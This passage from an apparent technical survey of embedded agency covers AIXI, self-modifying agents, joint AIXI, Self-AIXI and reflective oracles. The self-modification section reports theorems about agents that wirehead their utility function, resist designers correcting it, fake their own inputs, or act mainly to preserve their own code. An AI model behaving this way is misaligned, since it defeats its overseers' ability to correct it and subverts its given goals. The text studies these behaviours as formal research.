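He also describes a game in which nobody reads any code. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each of them 2 points. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, both get 1. Rob can find out how to exploit only through a long calculation that heats its processor, and Omega defects whenever it detects the heat. Rob does best by thinking very little and collecting 2 points. AIXI*tl* can't avoid running through its enormous list of programs before every action, so Omega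 defects and AIXI*tl* gets 1.

A reader suggested that Rob could run hot in every round and nearly always cooperate. Omega could then learn nothing from the heat, and an Omega that adapts would earn more by cooperating too. This is a good answer to that kind of Omega, but Soares intends one that has committed to defecting.

### Connecting the output to the program

If we connect AIXI*tl*'s output to its own program registers, it gains the command it was missing to rewrite itself. But once its first action installs a new program, the agent is no longer AIXI*tl*, and the theorems about AIXI*tl* no longer apply to it. As Soares says, we can't even be sure that the new program will have a model of its environment.

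The commenter Alex Mennen expected such a machine to perform very badly. At the first step it has no data, so it picks its replacement almost blindly, and the replacement is very unlikely to do anything useful. Mennen thought that any agent without detailed prior knowledge, including a naturalised one, would face this problem, and that it could succeed only if rewriting itself were hard enough to give it time to learn first.

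Another commenter proposed a safer connection, which works as follows:

1. The machine passes its current state to a protected copy of AIXI*tl* as a percept.
2. AIXI*tl* returns a program as its action.
3. The machine saves a backup and runs the program, which is written in a language whose programs always halt and can't reach the backup.
4. When the program finishes, the machine restores the backup and the cycle starts again.

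This machine can rewrite the first eight registers, play all five steps of Soares's game, and then resume running AIXI*tl* with the result. After enough games it could learn to win. It could also collect evidence for AGENT hypotheses, because it would repeatedly observe a program it had chosen taking over for a while. The proposal's author admitted that AIXI*tl* still wouldn't understand that it could die, and that the environment might interfere with the backup.

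Cole Wyeth has suggested a similar arrangement, in which an inner approximation of AIXI directs the computations of an outer layer and observes their progress along with its percepts. He compares this to the way people direct their attention. Both designs let AIXI*tl*, or something like it, try out other programs, but neither allows changes to the protected core.

### Formal models of self-modification

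Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, make rewriting part of every action. An action is a pair

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\,p_{t+1}),$$

where $\check a_t$ is what the agent does to the world and $p_{t+1}$ names the policy that will choose the next action. The names might be computer programs. Some policies have to go without a name, because there are always more policies than names. In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function instead, meaning the rule that scores histories between 0 and 1.

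What such an agent does depends on how it values the future. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, $u_t$ the utility function it has now, and $\pi$ the policy it is evaluating. An "ignorant" agent assumes that $\pi$ will go on choosing its actions whatever it rewrites. A "realistic" agent takes into account that the policy it names, $\pi_{k+1}$, will take over:

$$Q_t^{\text{ignorant}}=\mathbf{E}\bigl[u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi}\bigr],\qquad Q_t^{\text{realistic}}=\mathbf{E}\bigl[u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{k+1}}\bigr].$$

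A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to change its utility function to one that always returns 1. Suppose the program earns an average of 0.6 per step and $\gamma=0.9$. After the change, its utility would no longer depend on winning, and it would earn 0.1 per step as measured by its original utility function.

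| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of changing its utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The realistic agent's 1.5 is 0.6 for the present move plus $0.9\cdot0.1/(1-0.9)=0.9$ for all later moves. Each row reflects a theorem. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal after every history. An ignorant agent is indifferent between rewriting itself and not, so it might ruin itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function on the history that actually occurs.

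To prove the last theorem, suppose the agent considers naming a policy that would act badly after some possible percept. The percept has a positive probability, so naming this policy has a strictly lower value than naming the original one. An optimal agent therefore never names it, and the same argument applies at the next step. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved the weaker result that an agent won't modify itself if it makes changes only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that this holds even for ignorant agents, since an indifferent agent that needs a strict gain never changes anything. Their own theorem covers agents that break ties in any way.

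They classify agents built on a dualistic picture of the world as typically ignorant, which fits how AIXI treats its own later actions. V_V's construction makes AIXI realistic about a successor once AIXI gives weight to the right AGENT hypothesis, but AIXI remains ignorant about carrying on as it is.

The safety theorem assumes that the agent already knows what each rewrite would do and that percepts don't depend on the agent's code. The second assumption rules out the Precommitment game, where a realistic agent should rewrite itself because Omega pays \$100 for the right registers. Realism has drawbacks. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function. An agent that explores more than is optimal under its beliefs, as a Thompson sampling agent does, may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

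In an earlier model, the environment does the rewriting. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, take an agent closely modelled on AIXI and place its code in the environment, which can read and change it. The agent can also alter its own inputs, using a "delusion box". Their first main result is that, under reasonable circumstances, a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its code, because an agent that can give itself the highest reward at every step can gain more only by surviving for more steps. They also compare it with agents that seek a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge, and find that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves entirely as expected, since faked inputs don't help it learn about the world.

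*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further and defines intelligence for an agent whose environment computes it, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. On such a measure, the short program that beats Omega deserves full credit for winning. Wyeth objects that if the environment responds to the agent's code as well as its behaviour, the designer is building a tool for a particular job, and calling the result an agent may no longer mean much. This objection seems right for Rob's fixed program, which makes no choices, but it is less convincing for a machine that learns what Omega wants and then writes the program itself.

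### Does AIXI need upgrades?

Wyeth also doubts that exposed code matters much. He says such situations almost never arise in practice, and even the game with heat is far-fetched. The nearest human equivalent he can think of is a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern, a test most people would fail. Soares agrees that his own scenarios may be rare. But code is much easier to read than a brain, so machines could face this problem more often than people do.

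A stronger reply is that AIXI has no need to improve itself. If the environment responds only to actions, AIXI can send any command a successor would have sent. Since AIXI is Bayes-optimal, it never expects a successor's choices to earn more reward than its own. A faster program would not help either, because in the formal model the environment does not change until AIXI acts, however long the calculation takes. AIXI can expect more reward from a successor only if installing it brings some outside advantage, such as the direct connection to the motors in the crate example or Omega's cargo. Soares himself calls it a fine assumption that AIXI will remain AIXI.

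He objects that this makes AIXI a poor model of machines that do need to change. He has in mind an AI that repeatedly acquires new hardware and redesigns itself while keeping its goals. Wyeth agrees that the original theory does not cover self-improvement, but hopes that versions of AIXI placed inside their environment will.

Every machine someone could build is in this position. It runs out of time on hard problems, forgets things, and uses methods that a better program could replace. It has good reason to upgrade, but it can't predict in detail what a more capable version would do. If it could work out all of that version's choices in the time available, it could make them itself and wouldn't need the upgrade. A chess novice can be confident that a grandmaster will beat her without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. AIXI*tl* has an extreme form of this problem, since none of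 its candidate programs can run even the present version in the time allowed.

The machine can still estimate how well the new version will do overall. Suppose it tries both versions on 100 old problems, and the current version solves 50 while the new one solves 64. Laplace's rule puts their chances of solving the next problem at 51/102 (0.50) and 65/102 (about 0.64). The comparison is useful because it judges the current version by its record, like any other candidate. A planner that follows AIXI's formula would replace the 0.50 with the value of the best answers it can foresee. Wyeth notes that an approximation of AIXI with growing computing power might recheck its past actions and find that some weren't optimal. It would then learn that its actions don't always follow its policy, and it would have at least a partial record of its mistakes.

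A machine's results on old problems may be a poor guide to whether it should make a rewrite it can't undo. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program, therefore rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that also require a proof before they approve a change. They warn that such an agent may become inconsistent and approve obviously bad changes if it reasons too freely about its successors, or reject obviously good ones if it reasons too cautiously.

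The difficulty arises even when the successor is just a faster copy. Suppose the machine takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system $T$, that the action is safe, and the copy follows the same rule. To approve the copy in general, the machine has to prove in $T$ that whatever $T$ proves to be safe really is safe. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if $T$ proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove outright. The machine could approve a successor that relies on a weaker system, but then each generation would accept fewer proofs than the last. To keep the full strength of $T$, it would have to prove the safety of the copy's actions one by one, doing in advance much of the work the copy was meant to do.

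## Predicting one's own actions

The machine that drinks before its quiz and the machine that keeps its buggy program both go wrong because no hypothesis in $\mathcal{M}$ predicts what the machine itself will do. The obvious repair is to stop treating actions as inputs and let each hypothesis predict actions and percepts together, as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter observe that people usually assume without proof that this fails, and that nobody seems to have analysed it in detail. In their own analysis, they find a failure of prediction but leave open how the repaired agent would behave.

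### Joint AIXI

Solomonoff's mixture $\xi_U$ predicts a single string, which can be the whole record $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ of actions and percepts. To plan, the agent needs forecasts of percepts given actions. The map env extracts these from a joint distribution by keeping its percept forecasts and dropping its action forecasts. Joint AIXI is the policy that maximises expected reward under env($\xi_U$).

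Its forecast after history $h$ and action $a_t$ is

$$\xi_U(e_t\mid ha_t)=\sum_\nu w_\nu(ha_t)\,\nu(e_t\mid ha_t),\qquad w_\nu(ha_t)=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(ha_t)}{\xi_U(ha_t)},$$

where $w_\nu$ is the starting weight of $\nu$, and $\nu(ha_t)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the whole record, actions included. In AIXI's own mixture, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts. Here it also gains weight by predicting what the agent does, and the action the agent is still considering counts as part of the record. An agent that compares two actions therefore uses different weights for each.

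Suppose an agent is about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with another machine from the same factory. As in the game between twins, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses, one in which machines from this factory each cooperate with probability 0.9 and one in which that probability is 0.1. If the agent cooperates, its credence in the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance that the other machine cooperates becomes $0.9\cdot0.9+0.1\cdot0.1=0.82$.

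| | Actions as inputs | Actions as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other machine cooperates if the agent does | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Chance that it cooperates if the agent defects | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Expected reward from cooperating | 1.50 | 2.46 |
| Expected reward from defecting | 3.00 | 1.72 |

An agent defects if it treats its action as an input, whereas joint AIXI cooperates. Wyeth and Hutter classify joint AIXI's rule as a form of evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Under the rival view, causal decision theory, only the action's effects count. The agent's move does not affect the other machine's, so a causal decision theorist would use the middle column.

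An agent can have good reason to assume a link between the two machines. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that agents may resemble each other because they come from the same source or independently found the same solution to a problem. A universe with two similar agents also has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent whose prior favours short programs expects some similarity before it sees any evidence.

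Evidential reasoning can also mislead. The robot that answered its visitor to keep the warning light off reasoned this way, although answering had no effect on its chip.

Joint AIXI can predict its own mistakes, but its formula does not apply those predictions to its later actions. Suppose it controls the machine that answers at random after a glass of wine. After enough evenings, hypotheses that predict the random answers will have gained weight, which was impossible in AIXI's mixture. But joint AIXI plans with the same alternating sums and maxima as AIXI, so it still values the evening as if it will choose the right answer after drinking, and it drinks.

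### The copying environment

Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result concerns a very simple environment. The only percept is a reward of 0 or 1, which always equals the agent's last action.

By dominance, the total probability that AIXI's mixture gives to the correct percepts never falls below a fixed positive amount, whatever the agent does. In joint AIXI, however, the probability that env($\xi_U$) gives to the correct percepts falls to zero for some uncomputable sequence of actions, so its total log loss on the percepts grows without limit. The joint mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's, because dominance would require this probability to stay above a fixed fraction of the probability AIXI's mixture gives.

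This is surprising, because $\xi_U$ does dominate every computable distribution over records. But that guarantee covers the record as a whole. Consider the hypothesis that the actions are coin flips and the percepts copy them. On a record of $t$ steps it loses exactly $t$ bits, all of them on the actions. If its program has length $K$, the regret bound gives

$$L_a+L_e\;\le\;t+K,$$

where $L_a$ is the mixture's loss on the actions and $L_e$ its loss on the percepts. The percept loss alone can therefore be as large as $K+(t-L_a)$. If the mixture finds some pattern in the actions and loses only 900 bits on 1,000 of them, it may lose 100 bits plus $K$ on the percepts without breaking the bound. Whatever it saves on the actions, it is allowed to lose on the percepts. If the actions were computable, the entire record would be computable too, and $L_e$ would have a fixed limit. The trouble arises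 only when no program generates the actions.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives the proof. Its motivation is classification, where a learner sees a series of images and predicts the label of each. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no program generates the images, and the question is whether Solomonoff's mixture still learns the rule. Hutter had posed this question earlier, and experts had failed to answer it for six years. The paper's test case is a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it.

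To make the mixture fail, Lattimore and colleagues construct strings after which it assigns very little probability to either next bit. The construction fixes a number $n$ and starts with the empty string. It approximates the mixture's probabilities from below, and as soon as the estimate for one continuation exceeds $2^{-n}$, it appends the other bit. Each appended bit excludes a continuation with probability greater than $2^{-n}$, so this can happen only finitely often. Both continuations of the final string therefore have probability at most $2^{-n}$.

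The string itself is much more probable than that, because a program can run the whole construction given $n$, and specifying $n$ takes at most about $2\log_2 n$ bits. For $n=100$ this is about 13 bits. Ignoring constant factors, the string has a probability of about $2^{-13}$, while its continuations have at most $2^{-99}$ in total. Nearly all of the missing probability belongs to programs that print the string and then nothing more. The program that runs the construction is one of them, because it waits forever for an estimate to cross the threshold.

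Joining such strings, with $n$ growing quickly enough, produces an infinite sequence on which the mixture repeatedly assigns high probability to the sequence ending. To apply this to copying, we write every bit twice, once as the action and once as the percept. Some of the programs that stop then do so after the action and before the percept. Their share of the probability exceeds some fixed positive level infinitely often, so infinitely many of the probabilities that the mixture assigns to the actual percepts are below a fixed number less than one, and the product of all these probabilities goes to zero.

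In the long run, however, the probability the mixture gives the wrong bit tends to zero, and Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the right bit stays above some positive constant. A predictor that only had to guess the more likely bit would therefore eventually stop making mistakes. But the mixture can't rule out that the sequence will end. AIXI treats missing probability as death, so it might keep suspecting that its next action in this harmless environment will be its last.

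### What normalisation repairs

Since the lost probability goes to programs that stop, one can try to remove it. Solomonoff himself proposed to rescale the forecasts at each step so that they add up to one:

$$\hat\xi_U(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{\xi_U(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{x'}\xi_U(x'\mid x_{<t})}.$$

Most researchers omit this rescaling for technical convenience because it seldom matters, but Lattimore and colleagues prove that it matters here. If a computable rule correctly predicts the bits at certain positions in a binary sequence, the rescaled probabilities of those bits converge to one, even if the rest of the sequence is arbitrary. The result requires that, after any string, one can compute whether the rule makes a prediction and what it predicts.

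The proof works because a program that breaks the rule can be detected, so its output can be cut off at its first error. Doing this to every such program gives a machine whose programs each print one finite string and then nothing more, and each program must contain the information about where to stop. Along any infinite sequence, the weight of programs that print exactly the string so far becomes negligible compared with the weight of all the programs that print at least that much. (Lattimore and colleagues credit this fact to unpublished work by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky.) The programs about to make their first error therefore have a vanishing share of the total weight.

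Wyeth and Hutter apply the theorem to agents. In any deterministic environment in $\mathcal{M}$ that never stops sending percepts, including the copying environment, the normalised joint mixture learns to predict the percepts whatever the agent does. They think the result is unlikely to extend to stochastic environments, but the question is still open. Lattimore and colleagues also leave open how fast the mixture converges, so there is no counterpart to the regret bound that limits the total prediction error.

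Both results concern actions that an adversary chooses. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's actions come from a maximisation that is not one of its hypotheses, and they could not find a useful guarantee about those actions. The negative theorem therefore does not show that joint AIXI would ever fail in the copying environment. The reward there equals the action, so an agent that has understood the game chooses 1 at every step. A record of all ones is computable, and the mixture predicts it very well. To encounter the bad sequence, the agent would have to keep giving up rewards in a pattern that no program can produce. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. Wyeth has since returned to evidential decision-making, with a different predictor, in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025).

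Wyeth and Hutter also mention a compromise, which is to convert each joint hypothesis into an environment separately and then mix the results, whereas joint AIXI mixes first and converts afterward. The weights in this new mixture are updated only on percepts, so no sequence of actions can distort them, and it dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's. It still contains evidential reasoning, because $\xi_U$ is one of the hypotheses converted, and that hypothesis will gain weight if treating actions as evidence leads to better forecasts of percepts. They describe the mixture as giving some weight to both decision theories while judging them by causal standards. It might not be lower semicomputable, though, since the conversion need not preserve that property.

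### An agent that explains itself away

In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an agent that learns how its actions come about might draw an unwelcome conclusion. He imagines a machine that runs an approximation of AIXI inside an indestructible box. One wire brings in its percepts and another sends out its actions. The machine has worked out the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, and it now considers how its own outputs fit in. The table gives three of its hypotheses. The 50 bits for the last one are only an illustration.

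| Hypothesis | What the machine's outputs do | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| Control | They set the signal on the output wire | 10,000 |
| No control | Nothing, because the physics of the machine sets the signal | 0 |
| Password | Nothing, except that one particular 19-bit string brings a large reward | 50 |

All three hypotheses fit everything the machine has seen, since a simulation of the universe includes the machine and so already produces the right signal on the output wire. The control hypothesis needs extra code to specify where and when the machine's outputs override the physics, and Christiano considers 10,000 bits an optimistic estimate of its length. The machine is therefore nearly certain that its choices have no effect.

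This belief does not by itself lead to bad actions. If nothing the machine does makes a difference, every action has the same value, so the no-control hypothesis does not affect which action it chooses. The choice then depends on the remaining hypotheses, which Christiano expects to be mostly like the password hypothesis. The machine outputs the 19-bit string, gets no reward, and moves on to the next string. He adds that this only illustrates the kind of failure, and that the details would differ. If the machine somehow came to accept the control hypothesis, it would face the anvil problem again.

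Cole Wyeth has given two replies. The first is that Hutter's hypotheses receive the actions as a free input, so AIXI never has to explain where its actions come from. As long as its actuators do what its record shows, the record explains their movements perfectly, and from AIXI's perspective more simply than any physical account does. A commenter on *AIXI and Existential Despair* gave the example of a machine connected to a station that repeats its output. The program "it repeats my output" is much shorter than a physics that recomputes every output.

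Christiano could answer that his argument penalizes AIXI for connecting its actions to the right wire in a world that the hypothesis has to simulate anyway, not for predicting them. That connection is still needed when the actions are supplied as input. But the no-control hypothesis also has to predict the actions correctly, and no program can do this for AIXI itself after every history. Suppose the percepts reveal what the output wire did, and the best physical account loses 0.01 bits per step because it sometimes mispredicts the machine. Then the control hypothesis makes up its 10,000-bit disadvantage in a million steps. Wyeth's first reply therefore seems right for the ideal agent, as long as its actions remain hard to predict.

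It is less secure for a computable approximation, because some program does predict the machine's actions exactly, and the 10,000 bits would never be made up. Christiano saw a possible escape. The machine is part of the universe, so it can't run a full simulation of the universe to check that physics produces its outputs. It can check the control hypothesis at almost every step but the no-control hypothesis at only a few, and it may count each unchecked step against the no-control hypothesis. Christiano didn't want to rely on this, because he argued that a sensible reasoner gives some fixed credence to a theory holding where it hasn't been checked, as people do when they accept that brains obey physics. The machine might also observe its own hardware at work, or know that an algorithm produces its outputs.

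Wyeth's second reply is that even if Christiano were right, the strange considerations would probably cancel out. A commenter argued that for each program that adds a reward after some string, another of about the same length subtracts one. Christiano thought it outlandishly unlikely that everything would add up to normal behaviour. On his numbers, even if the password hypotheses cancelled to within one part in $2^{1000}$, the remainder would still outweigh the control hypothesis by a factor of about $2^{8950}$. The second reply therefore doesn't help much unless the first removes most of the 10,000 bits.

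Wyeth agrees that the argument is stronger against agents that use Solomonoff induction on actions and percepts together. In joint AIXI, however, it takes a different form. Suppose an approximation of joint AIXI has 99.9% credence in a physical theory that predicts with certainty that it will now go left. To evaluate going right, the agent has to condition on an action to which this theory gives probability zero, which reduces the theory's weight in that evaluation to zero. The value of going right then depends entirely on the hypotheses in the other 0.1%, which might be very odd. If they predict a large enough reward, the agent goes right and refutes the theory it was nearly sure of. Wyeth reports in the thread that he has implemented an approximation of this kind and that it "seems to work okay empirically".

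### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) also has the agent predict its own actions, but keeps those predictions separate from the agent's beliefs about the world. The motive was to avoid wasting computation, since AIXI searches through all possible futures at every step and then discards the results. The paper's agent, Self-AIXI, takes to its limit an idea used in game-playing systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which train a network to predict the moves their search recommends so that later searches can start from better guesses.

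The agent has the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies:

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a_t\mid h).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a class of policies, and $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ is the agent's credence that it is following $\pi$. It updates this credence on its own actions in the same way that it updates its beliefs about environments on percepts. To choose an action, it calculates

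$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a),$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. It optimises only the current action, and it forecasts the rest.

Suppose a robot repeatedly plays a game in which it earns 10 points if it makes three correct turns in a row, each to the left or the right. At first $\zeta$ treats every later turn as a coin toss. A correct first turn is then worth $10/4=2.5$ points and a wrong one is worth nothing, so the robot turns the right way, and it does the same at the other two turns. If $\zeta$ follows Laplace's rule for each turn, then after eight games it gives each correct turn a probability of 0.9, and a correct first turn is worth $10\times0.9^2=8.1$ points. As the robot plays more games, this value approaches 10, which AIXI would have calculated from the start by planning three turns ahead.

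Self-AIXI can also learn to avoid the wine. After enough evenings, $\zeta$ predicts a random answer after a drink and the right answer otherwise, so the agent expects more reward from staying sober. The machine with the buggy program would predict that it will keep stacking crates at its actual rate, so it would see the benefit of replacing the program. In both cases the agent predicts its future actions from its past ones, as a naturalised reasoner would.

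In exchange, Self-AIXI gives up joint AIXI's evidential reasoning. As Wyeth and Hutter explain, it assumes that its policy and its environment are independent, so its own actions give it no evidence about the environment. Converting its joint belief about the two into an environment gives AIXI's ordinary mixture, up to a constant factor. With only the two hypotheses in the example, Self-AIXI would defect against a machine from the same factory.

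Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected value converges to AIXI's on the histories Self-AIXI generates. If $\pi_S$ is in $\mathcal{P}$, $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent's actions by the same argument that shows $\xi$ learns to predict percepts. Once the self-forecasts are accurate, choosing the best current action no longer improves on what $\zeta$ predicted. Finally, they show that if no change to a single action would help, no larger change of plan would help much either.

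That step doesn't always hold. Suppose the robot can also earn 5 points by leaving the game at once and waiting for the next one to begin. Suppose too that $\zeta$ assigns credence 0.9 to a policy that always leaves but would turn at random if it ever stayed, and 0.1 to a policy that always leaves but would make every turn correctly. Staying is then worth $0.9\cdot1.25+0.1\cdot10\approx2.1$ points, so the robot leaves. Since both policies leave, its credences never change. If it had stayed, it would have made every turn correctly, so the second policy is its own. Although the robot knows everything about the game, its mistaken beliefs about its own policy keep it earning 5 points per game forever, where AIXI would earn 10.

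The proof excludes such cases with a condition that Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". It requires, roughly, that the value lost after an action the agent doesn't take be at most slightly greater than the value lost after the action it takes. They conjecture that the condition holds except for some exotic classes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls the condition slightly unnatural and notes that nobody has shown it for any choice of policies and environments.

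The theorem also requires the machine to carry out Self-AIXI's rule faithfully, which the drunk machine does not. Self-AIXI can therefore converge to AIXI and still avoid AIXI's mistake with the wine, since the two agents differ when the hardware does not follow the policy. Catt and colleagues also tested computable approximations of both agents in five environments. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two. These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about damage or self-knowledge because the tests compared self-prediction with planning.

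The remaining assumption is that the agent's own policy is in the mixture. Catt and colleagues suggest adding it to the class with some positive weight, as one can do with $\xi$, and leave the details to future work. But $\pi_S$ depends on $\zeta$. Adding the policy changes the agent's forecasts of its own actions, which can change the actions it prefers, and then it no longer follows the policy that was added. A suitable class must contain the policy that results from using that class, and the known way to build one relies on reflective oracles.

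## Hypothesis classes that contain the agent

More computing power alone would not give Self-AIXI a policy class that contains its own policy. A halting oracle can determine what any ordinary program will do, so an agent that uses one could have exact hypotheses about every ordinary program. But the agent itself is a program with a halting oracle, and its oracle can't determine in general what such programs will do. A stronger oracle could, but an agent that used it would have the same problem.

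Matching pennies is a small version of the problem. Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs that know each other's code and always predict each other correctly. If Ann shows heads, Bob will show tails, but then Ann does better with tails, and Bob would switch to heads. No pair of fixed choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly. In game theory, the players avoid this contradiction by choosing at random. If each shows heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing.

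### An oracle that may toss a coin

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, apply the same idea to prediction. Their oracle $O$ takes a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and answers whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The machine may toss coins, and it may also consult $O$. If $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ is the probability that it outputs 1, the oracle is reflective if it always obeys two rules:

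$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O\text{ answers yes},\qquad \lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O\text{ answers no}.$$

For a machine that always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must therefore answer correctly whenever the true probability is above or below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

Consider a contrary machine that asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and then does the opposite. It outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. We can try out different oracles:

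| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the machine outputs 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always no | No |
| 0 | 1 | Always yes | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Always no | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any | Yes |

The only consistent oracle answers yes to this query with probability 0.5. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.7, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

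A consistent answer exists because the oracle can randomise. As its chance of answering yes rises from 0 to 1, the contrary machine's chance of outputting 1 falls continuously from 1 to 0, so it must pass through 1/2, where the rules allow any answer. An oracle that can't randomise must give a definite yes or no, and either would be wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can be consistent for all machines and queries at once, using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists use to show that games have equilibria. They also prove a partial converse by constructing, for suitable finite sets of queries, a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers.

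An obliging machine makes the same query as the contrary one but outputs what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 1, which makes the answer correct. Always answering no is also consistent, as is tossing a fair coin, so the rules don't determine a single oracle.

The rules also leave some freedom when a machine might never finish. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. For thresholds in between, it may give either answer. A program that searches for the point where the answers change will find a number between 0.3 and 0.5 and can treat it as the probability of a 1. The oracle thus distributes the missing 0.2 between the two outputs and turns every semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution.

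This freedom explains why a reflective oracle need not reveal whether programs halt. Suppose a machine runs some program and outputs 1 if the program halts. If the program halts, the oracle must answer yes. If it never halts, the oracle may still answer yes, so a yes doesn't show that the program halts.

### Agents that consult the oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose that right is worth 0.7 and left is worth 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

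$$\frac{0.7-0.6+1}{2}=0.55$$

and asks whether this probability exceeds 1/2. The oracle has to answer yes, so the agent goes right. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and either answer leads to a best action. The oracle therefore breaks the ties that help to make exact AIXI so hard to compute.

The values may depend on other agents that use the same oracle. In matching pennies, Ann prefers heads if Bob shows heads with probability above 1/2, and tails if the probability is below 1/2. Bob has the opposite preferences. The oracle's only consistent answers make both choose at random with equal odds. *Reflective Oracles* proves that, in general, such agents play a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone, exactly when the oracle answers their queries consistently. Ann's world model needs no special category for players, because Bob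 is one of the programs in her environment.

For every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road and both drivers want to keep to the same side. It is an equilibrium for both to keep left, and also for both to keep right. The drivers predict each other correctly in either case, but the oracle determines which side they choose.

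### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, use these oracles to build a predictor that belongs to its own hypothesis class. Each hypothesis is a machine that reads the bits so far and outputs the next one, consulting the oracle if it wants to. To make a prediction, the reflective inductor takes these steps:

1. It picks a machine at random according to the prior, with the oracle filling in any missing probability.
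2. It works out the probability that this machine would have produced the data so far.
3. It keeps the machine with that probability, and otherwise starts again.
4. It runs the machine it has kept to get the next bit.

Suppose one of two equally likely machines outputs 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. After seeing two ones, the inductor keeps the first machine with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.01. It therefore picks the first machine with probability 81/82, as Bayes' theorem requires. Every step uses only coin tosses and the oracle, so the inductor is one of the machines it can pick.

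We can now repeat the diagonal argument against this inductor. An environment could consult the oracle about the inductor's forecast and output the less likely bit. This environment is in the class, and Fallenstein and colleagues report a theorem that the inductor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every such environment. In this one, the probability of a 1 converges to 1/2. An adversary that output 0 at every exact tie would still defeat the inductor, as in Putnam's construction. But no machine with this oracle can implement that rule, because the oracle is not guaranteed to reveal that a probability is exactly 1/2.

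Reflective AIXI adds actions and rewards in the same way. Its hypotheses include worlds with other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in one of them, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium. Unlike AIXI, it can have an exact hypothesis about a second agent of its own kind in a box.

Reflective AIXI can also represent some damage to its own memory that AIXI can't. A robot considered a shortcut through a field that would erase its memory of the code to a vault. An exact corruption function $f$ must compute what the robot would do with its remaining memories. No program can compute this for AIXI, but Reflective AIXI's policy is an oracle machine, so $f$ can run it on the shortened history. If there is no note beside the vault, the hypothesis that uses $f$ gives the shortcut its correct value of 1.01 points. If there is a note with the code, the hypothesis predicts that the robot will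 read it and earn 11 points.

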